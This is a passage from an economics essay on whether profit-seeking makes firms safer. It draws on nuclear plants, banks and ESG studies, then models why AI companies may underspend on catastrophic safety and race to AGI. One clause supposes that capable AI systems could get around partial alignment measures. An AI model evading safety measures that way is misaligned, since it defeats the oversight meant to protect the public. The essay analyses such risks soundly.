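The estimates are imprecise because the events are rare, but they still rule out even moderate increases. The reactors were also running more. Other researchers found that the transfers raised output by 10 percentage points, which gave each plant more hours in which something could go wrong. Per unit of electricity, the improvement in safety was larger, and it was statistically significant for malfunctions and enforcement actions.

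The likely reason is that a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells power at 4 cents per kilowatt-hour and saves 1 cent per kilowatt-hour in fuel and other costs when it stops. Each lost day costs its owner $720,000, and a lost month about $22 million. A regulated utility could pass some of that cost on to its customers, but a company selling at market prices could not. Preventing faults therefore became more profitable, although this was not obvious in advance, because maintenance can also require a shutdown.

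The owners of these plants gained a stronger incentive to run them well, and they seem to have responded by improving management in general. The study therefore shows that a stronger profit motive can make operations safer, but not how much of the extra profit came from safety. This is the common-cause explanation again, except that here the profit motive led to the better management.

Hausman (2014) gives several caveats in a summary for a London School of Economics website. Nobody can measure the risk of a meltdown directly, so she had to assume that plants with fewer small failures were also less likely to melt down. Owners don't pay the full cost of a catastrophe, because the law limits their liability. An owner about to close a plant has less reason to repair it. And the financial incentive depends heavily on a regulator that can shut down a plant it considers unsafe. Without such a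 regulator, an owner could keep running a faulty reactor and collect the revenue.

### Mutual insurance and peer inspection

Nuclear companies also put pressure on each other. After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, American utilities with reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include experienced staff from other companies, inspect each plant about every two years and give it a confidential grade. The heads of the companies learn each other's grades, so a bad one is embarrassing.

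The companies jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to plants and some of the income lost during long shutdowns. It takes INPO's grades into account when it sets premiums, so the owner of a badly run plant can pay more long before an accident happens. This partly solves the problem of slow feedback.

The companies have good reason to care about each other's plants. If an accident harms the public, the operator's insurance pays the first $500 million. After that, federal law requires the owners of all American reactors to contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, for a total of roughly $16 billion. Public reaction could cost them even more. After the meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011, Japan's other reactors went out of service within 14 months, and Germany closed eight of its own.

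Nobody has measured INPO's effect as well as Hausman measured the effect of the transfers. Unplanned shutdowns fell steeply in the 1980s and 1990s, but government regulation also became stricter after Three Mile Island. INPO inspected every plant, so there is no comparison group, and INPO alone can't explain why the transferred plants improved more than the others. It may still have helped their new owners, since a company that wants to avoid shutdowns can learn a lot from people who run other reactors.

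### Banks with powerful risk managers

A bank can take on tail risk more easily than an airline or a nuclear plant, and the risk pays immediately. A trader who buys securities that yield a little extra but would collapse in a crisis reports higher profits every year until the crisis comes. Banks employ risk managers to prevent this, but traders and executives often have more power.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of how powerful risk managers were at 72 large American banks. The index combined six facts, including whether the bank had a chief risk officer, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how often the board's risk committee met. They measured a bank's tail risk as the average fall in its share price on the worst 5 percent of trading days each year.

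Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns in the crisis years of 2007 and 2008. A bank one standard deviation above average on the index had about 11 percent lower tail risk. How these banks avoided losses is less clear. They first appeared to hold fewer risky mortgage securities, but that difference was no longer significant after adjusting for the disproportionately large holdings of the very largest banks.

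The objection is that cautious banks both take fewer risks and hire strong risk managers. Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence for this. Banks that suffered badly in the 1998 Russian financial crisis still had weaker risk management than other banks in the years that followed, and they did not strengthen it any more than the others did.

To try to remove this selection effect, the researchers compared each bank with itself over time. This took out any permanent culture of caution, and higher scores still predicted lower tail risk the next year. But a bank might become more cautious and strengthen its risk management at the same time. So they also predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their controls between 1998 and 2000, which should not depend on that bank's own attitude to risk. The result held in this test and when they controlled for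 the bank's past tail risk.

These methods are helpful but not decisive. Banks of similar size often have similar businesses and face similar rules, so the changes at other banks may reflect these shared conditions as well as their risk managers. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude only that changing attitudes to risk can't explain the whole result.

The financial benefit of strong controls was less visible in calm years. From 1995 to 2010, banks that scored one standard deviation higher had a return on assets about 0.17 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 1.07 percent, but the link was stronger during the crisis. Outside the crisis, the score was not linked to share returns. Executives paid in shares would therefore have seen little reward for a strong risk department until 2007, and by then it was too late to build one.

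The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 later made these arrangements compulsory for larger listed banks. Those with at least $10 billion in assets had to set up a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion also had to appoint a chief risk officer. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, compared banks that the law forced to change with banks that already complied, and banks just above the size thresholds with banks just below them. Neither the committees nor the officers reduced risk, and there was weak evidence that the officers increased it.

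This doesn't directly contradict the earlier study, which measured how much power risk managers had, not just whether a bank employed one. A bank that appoints a chief risk officer only because the law requires it can easily ignore that person's advice. Good controls also seem to matter most in a crisis like 2008, and there was none in the years after the law. But the reform is better evidence about cause, and it suggests that the earlier correlation arose partly because banks that choose to give risk managers power differ from other banks in other ways.

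### When markets rewarded care

Profit-seeking improved safety most clearly at the nuclear plants, where a fault could stop revenue the same day. Boeing stood to lose far more money, but the losses took years to arrive. Bank risk managers turned down profitable trades every quarter and saved their banks money mainly in a crisis. How soon neglect leads to losses therefore seems to matter at least as much as the size of those losses.

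Even nuclear plants get quick feedback on only some precautions. Repairing a pump prevents shutdowns as well as meltdowns, so it earns money in an ordinary year, but a higher sea wall brings no financial return unless a large tsunami strikes. In 2008, the owner of the Fukushima plant calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could hit it. The company commissioned further study but did not raise the plant's defences, and waves of roughly that height flooded the plant in 2011.

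For safety to pay, the firm also has to bear the loss from an accident. Japan's government estimates that the Fukushima disaster cost more than 23 trillion yen, or around $150 billion, about nine times what American reactor owners would together have to contribute after an accident. In banking, deposit insurance and the expectation of a government rescue similarly give lenders less reason to charge a reckless bank more.

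When one firm's failure hurts its rivals, they have a reason to make each other take care, but they also need a way to do it. American banks share the cost of each other's failures through deposit insurance. After Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank collapsed in 2023, the government charged other banks more than $16 billion to cover the losses. Those banks had had no right to inspect or grade either one beforehand. Reactor owners can inspect and grade each other through INPO, partly because there are few of them and they don't compete much for the same customers.

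Regulators created much of the financial reward for safety in these industries. Most of what the 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing came from regulators grounding the plane, and a nuclear plant's owner fears faults partly because the regulator can close the plant. An airline would have lost at most a few weeks' revenue if the only penalty for a crash had been passengers avoiding it.

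## Responsibility ratings and share returns

Banks with powerful risk managers gave their shareholders better returns during the financial crisis, but not in ordinary years. Researchers have looked for a similar effect in other industries by comparing companies with good and bad responsibility ratings. Most of these are ESG ratings, in which worker safety is one of dozens of items. The best-known studies found that companies with better ratings had higher share returns, and investors and politicians have cited them as proof that responsibility pays. But share returns are a poor guide to whether a practice is profitable, even when they are measured perfectly.

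### What a share's return measures

A share's price depends on how much profit investors expect and on the return they require for holding it. If a company pays out the same profit every year,

price = yearly profit per share / required return

Suppose a company earns $10 per share a year and investors require a 10 percent return, so a share costs $100. A safety programme then raises profit to $11 per share. Once investors understand this, the price rises to $110, and existing shareholders gain 10 percent. Anyone who buys later pays $110 for $11 a year, which is still a 10 percent return. A researcher who starts measuring returns after the price has risen will find no benefit, even though the programme raised profit.

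Investors may also like owning safe companies and accept a lower return from them, say 8 percent.

| Situation | Yearly profit per share | Required return | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety programme | $10 | 10% | $100.00 |
| Programme raises profit | $11 | 10% | $110.00 |
| Programme raises profit, and investors like safe firms | $11 | 8% | $137.50 |
| Programme lowers profit, and investors like safe firms | $9 | 8% | $112.50 |

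When investors like safe firms, a safe company's cost of capital, the return it has to offer investors, falls. To raise $100 million by selling new shares, it has to give up $8 million of profit a year instead of $10 million. Later buyers of its shares earn only 8 percent, so safety looks bad for shareholders even though the company benefits. In the last row, the share price rises even though the programme loses money.

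A gradual change in investors' tastes can be even more misleading. Suppose profit stays at $10, but the required return falls from 10 to 8 percent over ten years, and the price climbs steadily from $100 to $125. Shareholders then earn between 10.4 and 12.3 percent a year throughout the decade. A study of those years would find that responsible companies beat the market, although their profits had not changed and future buyers should expect only 8 percent. (The same problem arises with the rising share price of an AI company such as Anthropic.)

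Investors seem to take responsibility into account. Researchers at two French business schools and Cornell University asked more than 300 financial professionals how they value companies. According to the pensions magazine IPE, investors who thought companies with low ESG scores carried more long-term risk often required a higher return from them. Sund and Dreyer (2025) cite research showing that a preference for responsible firms raises those firms' share prices.

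It is less clear how much this lowers the cost of capital. If some investors avoid a company, others can buy its shares slightly more cheaply, which limits the effect. *Tilting the Wrong Firms* (2026) cites recent evidence that investors may not be able to do much to help sustainable firms expand this way.

### Sustainable companies and their matched pairs

The most influential study in this field is *The Impact of Corporate Sustainability on Organizational Processes and Performance* (Eccles, Ioannou and Serafeim, 2014). It matched 90 American companies that had voluntarily adopted environmental and social policies by 1993 with 90 that had adopted few. The companies in each pair were in the same industry and had similar size, profitability, debts, sales relative to assets and growth prospects. The study then compared the two groups' results from 1993 to 2010.

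The researchers calculated abnormal returns, meaning returns beyond those expected from market movements and a few well-known patterns, such as small companies often having higher returns than large ones. With companies weighted by market value, the sustainable group had an abnormal return of 0.96 percent a month and the other group 0.59 percent. That gap of about 4.4 percentage points a year is very large. When every company counted equally, the figures were 0.57 and 0.39 percent, so much of the advantage came from the largest companies. Eccles and colleagues concluded that sustainable companies "significantly outperform their counterparts" in share returns and accounting profits.

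Andrew King, a management researcher at Boston University, reports in *Do Sustainable Companies Have Better Financial Performance* (2024) that he tried to reproduce the financial results and could not. The main obstacle was matching the companies. The original paper gave each company a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it was, given its size and finances, to be in the sustainable group. A footnote seemed to say that in 88 of the 90 pairs, both companies were in the same sector and had scores within 0.01 of each other. King could find matches that close for an average of only nine companies. Even in simulations that made matching easier, he found only 12 to 20.

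King also did not know which 90 companies the researchers had used, so he drew 90 at random from a list of 109 candidates. He did this 400 times and matched each set using four different limits on how far apart the scores could be. The sustainable companies had higher share returns in almost three-quarters of the resulting 1,600 versions of the study, but the difference was not statistically significant in any of them. For accounting profits, most estimates favoured the less sustainable companies. King got broadly similar results when he assigned the "sustainable" label at random within each pair.

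King's replication shows that the evidence for a large benefit from sustainability is much weaker than it seemed, but it can't rule one out. The 1,600 versions reuse the same companies, so they are far from independent tests. Many of the closely matched versions also had very few pairs. In a typical one, the sustainable companies returned 0.41 percentage points a month more, or about 5 points a year, and even that gap was not statistically significant. King may also have had different ratings from the original study, because Refinitiv, which supplied them, has since rewritten many of its historical scores.

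King also found problems that don't depend on his replication. The original paper described the equal-weighted difference in share returns as significant at the 10 percent level, but King calculated from the paper's figures that the p-value had to be between 0.17 and 0.39. The paper reported no significance tests for its four comparisons of accounting profits, which left one significant result out of six. King put the probability of getting at least one by chance at 26 percent, though this is probably too high because the six measures overlap.

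Another weakness is that King included only companies that lasted from 1993 to 2010. This removed 31 percent of his sample, mostly companies that had been founded too late, been taken over or failed. In his typical versions, both groups had positive abnormal returns, probably because only survivors were left. An investor in 1993 could not have known which companies would survive, so nobody could have earned these returns by following the strategy.

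Eccles and his co-authors did not answer King's emails, but they later confirmed to the editors of *Management Science* that the word "not" was missing from the sentence about the equal-weighted returns, where the difference was not significant. The journal printed an erratum in 2025. According to IPE, the researchers also corrected a coding error, which reduced the reported advantage from 4.8 to 4.4 percent.

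In a commentary published in 2026, they accepted that the footnote did not describe how they had matched companies in the main analysis. They called this a failure of communication and said their findings stood. King replied that without a correct account of the matching, "the article's causal claims collapse". He says *Management Science* lets only a paper's authors request a correction, though it allowed him to submit a comment for review.

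King's argument is stronger. The difference in returns could be attributed to sustainability only if the two groups were alike in other ways, and the evidence for that was the close matching in the footnote. Even close matching would have left differences in management. The 4.4 percent difference may still correctly describe what happened to these particular companies.

### Issues that matter to an industry's profits

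ESG ratings combine issues that could affect a company's profits with others that probably won't. Worker safety, for example, matters more to a mining company than to a software company. In *Corporate Sustainability*, Khan, Serafeim and Yoon (2016) tested whether separating the two kinds of issue gives clearer results. They took ratings of American companies on more than fifty issues and used guidance from the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB), a non-profit, to decide which were financially material in each industry. Serafeim had served on SASB's Standards Council, as the paper discloses.

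Khan and colleagues measured how much each company's score on material issues had changed, beyond what changes in its size, profitability, debts and other characteristics would predict. They then compared the fifth of companies that had improved most with the fifth that had improved least. The most improved companies had higher returns over the next year, and their accounting profits also grew faster. Improvements on immaterial issues had no such benefit.

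This design is better than comparing companies by their overall scores, because it uses changes in scores and measures returns afterwards. But if investors price shares correctly, an improvement that anyone could see should not be followed by high returns. Khan and colleagues explain that SASB's classification did not exist during the period they studied, so investors could not tell which improvements mattered until profits rose. If that is right, the extra return was a reward for knowing something that other investors didn't. It should shrink now that the classification is public, even if material improvements are as profitable for the company as before.

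Berchicci and King (2022), whose paper is also titled *Corporate Sustainability*, reproduced the original estimate but concluded that it was a "statistical artifact". They used a model uncertainty analysis, which repeats a study under many reasonable sets of choices to see how often the result survives. Researchers must choose which controls to include, how to group companies and how to assign rated issues to SASB's categories. Five choices with two options each give 32 versions of a study. If there were no real effect and the versions were independent, there would be an 81 percent chance of at least one result significant at the 5 percent level. Real versions overlap, so the chance is lower, but a single significant result is still much weaker evidence than its p-value suggests. Berchicci and King also used machine learning to look for the issues that had mattered to investors in the past,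 and concluded that it might be difficult to get accurate guidance from these ratings.

*Material ESG Alpha* (2023) also reproduced the result, finding an abnormal return of 0.22 percent a month, or about 2.7 percent a year. But larger, more profitable and slower-growing companies were more likely to improve their scores on material issues, and profitable companies that invest cautiously have tended to have high share returns anyway. After the researchers adjusted for this, the abnormal return was indistinguishable from zero.

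They then built a portfolio of large, profitable, slow-growing companies without looking at ESG scores. Its returns and overall ESG score were indistinguishable from those of the portfolio chosen for material improvements. An investor could therefore have got similar returns and a similar score by reading company accounts. They also found that a family of Bloomberg stock indices based on SASB's framework did no better than comparable ordinary indices.

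These two criticisms partly conflict. If the result depends on arbitrary choices, there may be no pattern to explain, but *Material ESG Alpha* treats the pattern as real and explains it by profitability. Adjusting for profitability, like controlling for past profits, could also hide a real benefit because, as the paper says, material improvements may still affect profits. Either way, the 2016 result is poor evidence that responsibility raised returns, because investors who ignored responsibility could have earned the same returns.

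### Proposals that passed or failed by a few votes

A better way to separate responsibility from good management is to compare companies where chance determined which ones adopted a policy. Flammer (2015), in *Does Corporate Social Responsibility Lead to Superior Financial Performance?*, did this using close shareholder votes, a form of the cut-off design described earlier. Shareholders of American companies can put social and environmental proposals to a vote at the annual meeting.

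On the day of the vote, companies where a proposal narrowly passed had a share return 0.92 percentage points higher than companies where one narrowly failed. Their profits, sales growth and output per worker also improved later. Researchers who repeated the analysis with votes from 2006 to 2018 estimated a same-day difference of 1.22 points. The true effect of a policy may be larger, because these votes are usually advisory and boards can ignore them. If passing raised the chance of adoption by 50 percentage points, a gain of 0.92 percent would imply that the policy was worth about 1.8 percent of the company's value.

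The comparison between narrow passes and narrow failures is the strongest evidence in the field that responsible policies can raise a company's value, because better management can't easily explain which side of the line a vote fell on. But the proposals were mostly cheap, typically asking a company to publish a sustainability report, set environmental goals or ban discrimination against gay employees. For a company worth $10 billion, a gain of 0.92 percent is $92 million, which seems a lot for a report or a policy statement. Some of the rise may have come from what the vote revealed about shareholders. If that led investors to accept a return of 9.91 percent instead of 10, the share price would rise by about the same percentage without any change in profit. The companies' accounts later improved, which suggests that this wasn't the whole explanation.

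Expensive safety work is also unlikely to appear in a sample of close votes. A proposal that would clearly cost shareholders a great deal will lose by a wide margin. Votes are close when shareholders disagree, which usually means that the cost is small or the benefit is hard to judge. A company considering whether to delay its main product by six months for safety tests can learn very little from these votes.

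Some of the gain may also come at competitors' expense. *Peer Effects of Corporate Social Responsibility*, which also studied close votes, found that after a proposal passed and the company carried it out, its competitors adopted similar practices. Competitors that had more trouble catching up had significantly lower share returns around the time of the vote. Suppose a company spends $2 million on a policy and attracts customers worth $9 million in profit, all from three rivals. It gains $7 million. If the rivals then adopt the policy too, the customers have no reason to switch, and each company is $2 million worse off than before. A study of the first company alone would suggest that the policy pays, although the industry as a whole earns less. (The policy may still be good for workers or the public.)

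### Companies that can afford good ratings

Companies may also become responsible because they have money. In *Financial Constraints on Corporate Goodness*, Hong, Kubik and Scheinkman (2012) tested this using the internet bubble of the late 1990s, when soaring share prices made it easier for companies short of money to raise it. Those companies' responsibility scores rose temporarily compared with those of companies that had always had enough money. Permanent differences in management can't explain a temporary rise. The boom could also have improved scores in other ways, for example by making companies treat staff better to compete for them, but the result is good evidence that money can come before responsibility.

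*Material ESG Alpha* found the same order of events in ordinary years, with larger and more profitable companies going on to improve their scores. It suggests that these companies have more to spend on ESG activities and on reports for rating agencies, and that they may have better managers. The spending on reports is a problem for anyone using ratings to judge safety, because a company can raise its score by spending more on reporting without preventing any accidents.

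A well-known study by Cheng and colleagues (2014) found that responsible companies had better access to finance, which supported causation in the other direction, from responsibility to money. If so, responsibility would partly pay for itself. But King (2025), in *Does corporate social responsibility increase access to finance*, judged the finding unsound because of limits in the study's method. The evidence that money leads to responsibility is therefore stronger than the evidence for the reverse.

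### What an investor can infer from a safety rating

A company with a good safety rating is probably larger, more profitable and better managed than average. Investors can learn most of this from its accounts, so the share price probably reflects it already. Unless an investor has a specific reason to think the market has overlooked something, she should expect a normal return, or a slightly lower one if many investors prefer safe companies.

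A responsibility rating may be evidence about safety itself, depending on how the agency produced it. Scores based on injury records or independent audits are useful, since certified workplaces do have fewer injuries, but scores based on published policies are much less useful. Neither kind is much help in judging the risk of rare disasters.

Some investors buy highly rated shares as insurance, expecting them to do better in a crisis. IPE describes research by the investment firm Morningstar on the 14 trading days after the United States announced new tariffs in April 2025. Shares with low ESG risk did better than those with high risk on 10 of those days. If each day were a coin toss, a result at least that good would happen about 9 percent of the time, so this is only weak evidence. If the shares do provide insurance, investors should expect lower returns in calm years in exchange.

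A rating is even less useful to a company deciding whether to spend more on safety, because it doesn't show what harm further spending would prevent or who would otherwise pay for that harm.

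## How much safety a profit-seeking company will buy

How much a company will spend on safety depends on how much harm the next dollar prevents and how much of that harm the company would otherwise pay for. We can use a short model to compare the most profitable level of spending with the level that would be best for everyone.

### A model of the safety budget

Suppose a company's product could cause a disaster that does L dollars of harm. If the company spends nothing on safety, the probability of the disaster is p0. Spending s lowers it to p0 e^(−ks), where k measures how effective the spending is. The company bears a share f of the harm, through compensation, fines and lost customers, and other people bear the rest. Its total expected cost is

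cost = s + f p0 L e^(−ks)

One more dollar of safety adds a dollar to the first term and takes k f p0 L e^(−ks) dollars off the second. The company should keep spending until that saving has fallen to one dollar, which happens at

s* = ln(k f p0 L) / k

(If k f p0 L is less than 1, even the first dollar loses money, and the company spends nothing.) To find the best level for everyone, set f to 1, so that all of the harm counts. The company's spending falls short of that level by

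shortfall = ln(1/f) / k

For example, suppose the disaster has a 10 percent probability and would do $5 trillion of harm, a fifth of which the company would bear. Suppose also that k is 1 per billion dollars, so each billion spent on safety removes 63 percent of the remaining risk. These numbers are invented, but harm on that scale isn't hard to imagine. US policymakers value a life at around $10 million (Jones 2025, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*), so $5 trillion corresponds to 500,000 deaths.

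Before it spends anything on safety, the company has an expected loss of $100 billion. It therefore spends ln(100) billion dollars, or $4.6 billion, which lowers the probability of disaster to 0.1 percent. The best level of spending for everyone is ln(500) billion dollars, or $6.2 billion, which would lower the probability to 0.02 percent, a fifth of what the company leaves.

| Safety spending | Saves the company ($ billion) | Saves everyone, company included ($ billion) |
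|---|---|---|
| First billion | 63.2 | 316.1 |
| Second billion | 23.3 | 116.3 |
| Third billion | 8.6 | 42.8 |
| Fourth billion | 3.1 | 15.7 |
| Fifth billion | 1.2 | 5.8 |
| Sixth billion | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| Seventh billion | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Here, the first $1 billion spent on safety saves the company $63 billion, and the whole programme saves it $99 billion, more than $21 for every dollar spent. The company still spends too little, because its last dollar saves it only one dollar but prevents five dollars of harm in total. Spending the missing $1.6 billion would prevent $4 billion of expected harm.

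As long as f stays the same, a bigger disaster doesn't widen the gap, because the company spends more too. But this assumes the company estimates the risk correctly. If its managers thought the probability of disaster was 1 percent when it was really 10 percent, they would spend only $2.3 billion and leave a true risk of 1 percent, 50 times the best level.

### When safety is hard to buy

The shortfall is much larger when safety spending is less effective. If k is 0.1 instead of 1, the company spends $23 billion, while the best level for everyone is $39 billion. If k is 0.01, the company spends nothing and leaves the risk at 10 percent, although spending $161 billion to cut it to 2 percent would be best for everyone. Nobody knows the value of k for alignment work. If reliable alignment turns out to be cheap, the profit motive alone may bring companies fairly close to the best level of spending,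 but if it is expensive, they may spend far less than the public would want.

The result also depends on the shape of the curve. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, studied the same kind of decision for firms protecting data from attackers. They used two families of curves, one of which has the same shape as the exponential curve above. Risk falls more slowly in the other family, whose simplest curve is p0 / (αs + 1), where α plays the role of k.

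With α equal to 1 per billion dollars, the company in the example would spend $9 billion, and the best level of spending would be $21.4 billion. The remaining risks would be 1 percent and 0.45 percent. The company's remaining risk is 2.2 times the risk at the best level of spending, compared with five times under the exponential curve. But underspending costs society more, about $15 billion in expectation compared with $2.4 billion, because much more risk remains.

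Gordon and Loeb are best known for showing that, on either kind of curve, a firm should never spend more than about 37 percent of its expected loss. The company in the example is well within this limit, spending 4.6 percent on the exponential curve and 9 percent on the slower one. The rule is misleading as a guide to public policy because it is based only on the firm's own loss. If the firm bears a fifth of the harm, the limit is about 7 percent of the total expected harm.

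The 37 percent limit also assumes that firms can buy safety in small amounts. Suppose the only effective measure is a single project that removes the risk entirely. The company would pay up to $100 billion, its entire expected loss. If the project cost $150 billion, the company would refuse, even though the project would prevent $500 billion of expected harm. Alignment could plausibly be like this, if partial solutions fail once AI systems are capable enough to get around them.

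Gordon and Loeb found that a firm may do best to leave its most vulnerable data unprotected. In one of their examples, with a potential loss of $400,000, the firm should spend nothing if an attack has less than roughly a 10 percent chance of succeeding or more than a 70 percent chance. In the second case, the data costs too much to defend. Leaving it unprotected is sensible if the firm owns the data and bears the loss, but much less acceptable if the neglected hazard endangers other people.

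The model also excludes catastrophic losses. A firm that could be ruined would probably pay more than $1 billion to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing $100 billion, so it might spend more on safety than the model predicts. But shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, which can make a company spend less.

### Why the company's share of the harm is low

The company's share, f, is sometimes high. Boeing's losses from the 737 MAX crashes were more than four times the official value of the lives lost, so its f was above 4.

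External harm is the most obvious reason for a low f. A customer unhappy with an AI system can stop paying for it, but a hospital hit by a cyberattack planned with that system may never have been a customer. The hospital can only sue, and it may never find out which model the attackers used. Even customers may be unable to reward a careful company. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, published by the Bank of Canada, models firms whose security spending is hidden from clients. In the model, firms can try to signal their spending to attract clients, but they still invest too little.

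Even if the law made a company pay for all the losses it caused, the company might not have the money. Shavell (1986) pointed out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 in assets will treat a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000. A judgment-proof company, meaning one that can't pay in full, therefore takes too little care and may take on activities it would avoid if it had to pay for all the damage. Shavell's example is a utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. An AI company could likewise release a system that would not be worth the risk however much the company could afford to spend on safety.

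Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a company, the prospect of an even larger one gives it no reason to spend more on safety. The f of 0.2 in the example fits a company worth $1,000 billion that could do $5,000 billion of harm. If the harm rose to $50,000 billion, the company could still lose only $1,000 billion, so it would still spend $4.6 billion. The best level of spending would rise to $8.5 billion, and the remaining risk would be 50 times what it would be at that level.

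Shavell found that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule, which makes a company liable only if it took less than proper care. Proper care then removes the liability altogether, whereas under strict liability, where the company pays however careful it was, care only makes a payment less likely. Suppose courts treat $6.2 billion of safety spending as proper care. A company worth $1,000 billion would choose to be negligent, because spending $4.6 billion and accepting an expected liability of $1 billion would cost it only $5.6 billion in total. But a company worth more than about $1,840 billion would comply, even though $1,840 billion would cover only 37 percent of the harm. The rule works only if a court can determine what proper care would have been, which is hard for alignment work because researchers disagree about which methods are adequate.

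Character.AI, a chatbot company, is a recent example of both the strength and the limits of liability. Several families sued it, alleging that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using its product. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The company also blamed high development costs and had more than $50 million in debt, Law360 reported in *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

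The threat of paying damages can therefore contribute to a company's failure, which should worry other chatbot makers. But people with claims against a bankrupt company usually have to share whatever it has left. Character.AI listed more than 200 creditors and other interested parties, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), and Law360 reported that the auction of its assets would start from a $20 million bid by Disney. If a company with $50 million in assets could do $500 million of harm, no court can raise its f above 0.1. Like the struggling factories whose injury rates rose under competition from Chinese imports, a start-up that may soon run out of money has little reason to worry about a lawsuit that might be decided after it has closed.

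Rivals' ability to copy safety research has a similar effect. Suppose five equally risky AI companies each pay in full for the harm they cause. One develops a safer training method and the other four copy it for free, which makes all five companies' systems safer. The first company pays the whole cost of the research but gets only a fifth of the benefit, so its effective f is again 0.2. It could keep the method secret and perhaps win customers with it, but the other four companies' systems would remain as dangerous as before.

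Finally, a company may care little about losses that are years away. If its investors require a return of 15 percent a year, a loss ten years from now counts for only a quarter of its size. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a paper on insuring frontier AI (2025), notes that safety investment may serve a company's long-term interests but still lose out to the short-term race for market dominance, especially at start-ups under pressure to raise revenue quickly. These causes also compound. A company that would pay for half the harm, and discounts it to a quarter because of the delay, has an f of 0.125. (The public discounts future harm too, but usually at a much lower rate.)

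### What competition does to safety spending

Economists disagree about whether competition makes AI companies spend more or less on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that competition can increase spending. In the paper's model, one provider supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The chatbot lowers the agencies' costs but sometimes makes mistakes, like giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. When it does, the agency using it is fined or its reputation suffers. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for extra safety training.

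The agencies generally invest more than the amount that would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. That is a gain for the agency but not for the industry, since the rivals lose what it wins. In Tsoy's formulas, an agency's incentive to invest is larger than the industry's by a factor of

(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

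where m is the number of agencies and γ, between 0 and 1, is how similar their products are. With five agencies and a γ of 0.8, the factor is 3.7. If doubling the safety data halves the number of accidents, each agency then collects about 1.9 times as much data as would maximise their joint profit.

But adding competitors can make each product less safe, because each agency then has fewer sales and so less to gain from reducing its costs. Under the same assumptions, going from two agencies to ten lowers each agency's level of safety by about 38 percent, unless the provider makes up the difference. The provider has some reason to do so, because its own training benefits every agency at once.

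The provider, a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, may still invest too little. In the main version of the model, a provider does not pay for accidents and earns money from safety only by charging higher fees, so it must share the gains with its customers. If bargaining gives it half of the gains, it may do only a quarter of the safety training that would be best for the industry, assuming subscription fees and training data that transfers moderately well to the agencies' tasks. As long as the agencies also invest, they make up the difference, but at a higher cost. Tsoy argues that adding rival providers would lower fees without changing safety investment if customers find it costly to switch.

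Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study those risks and are more pessimistic about competition. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely. When more firms share the same total industry resources, they put more into speed and less into safety.

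A simpler race, invented here for illustration, gives some intuition for this result. Suppose each firm splits its budget between speed and safety. Its chance of winning equals its share of all the money spent on speed, and the chance that its system is safe equals the share of its own budget spent on safety. A firm gets the prize only if it wins and its system is safe. With n identical firms, each spends (n − 1) / (2n − 1) of its budget on speed. The winning system is therefore dangerous a third of the time with two firms and 47 percent of the time with ten. A firm in a crowded race has little chance of winning unless it spends heavily on speed, so it has less to lose by neglecting safety.

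Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a certain number of firms, companies keep racing even though they would expect to lose from reaching AGI. Dziuda explains in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that this happens because a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. Suppose the prize is worth 200, a catastrophe costs every firm 100, and ten firms racing have a 30 percent chance of causing one. A firm with a one-in-ten chance of winning if there is no catastrophe expects to gain 14 from the prize and lose 30 from the catastrophe, a net −16. If it drops out and the risk falls to 29 percent, it expects −29. Each firm therefore stays in, although all ten would be better off if nobody raced.

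*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further, concluding that the size of the catastrophe doesn't deter racing at all, because it appears in every player's payoff and cancels out. This is exactly true only if a firm's own decision doesn't affect the chance of a catastrophe. In the example, dropping out lowers the risk by one percentage point, so a firm would drop out if a catastrophe would cost it more than 1,400. A model by Fudenberg and Koh, described in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), also contradicts this conclusion. In that model, two firms race constantly when the risk is low, but not when it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace.

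Tsoy and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach different conclusions mainly because they start from different assumptions.

| Assumption | Tsoy | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What can go wrong | Frequent, limited accidents | One catastrophe |
| Who loses from it | The firm that had the accident | Every firm, whoever caused it |
| What safety costs the firm | Money | Speed |
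| Reward for beating rivals | More sales | Being first to AGI |

Both models could be right about the same AI company. It might spend a lot to stop its chatbot from giving bad legal advice, because customers notice and can go elsewhere, but cut short its tests for dangers that customers would never see. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* takes roughly this view. It argues that fierce competition will produce considerable safety investment for many types of accident, partly because such investment is hard to separate from improving the product. It also argues that companies neglect catastrophic risks, citing stories about leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. These stories are weak evidence because they don't show how much testing the same firms would have done without competitors.

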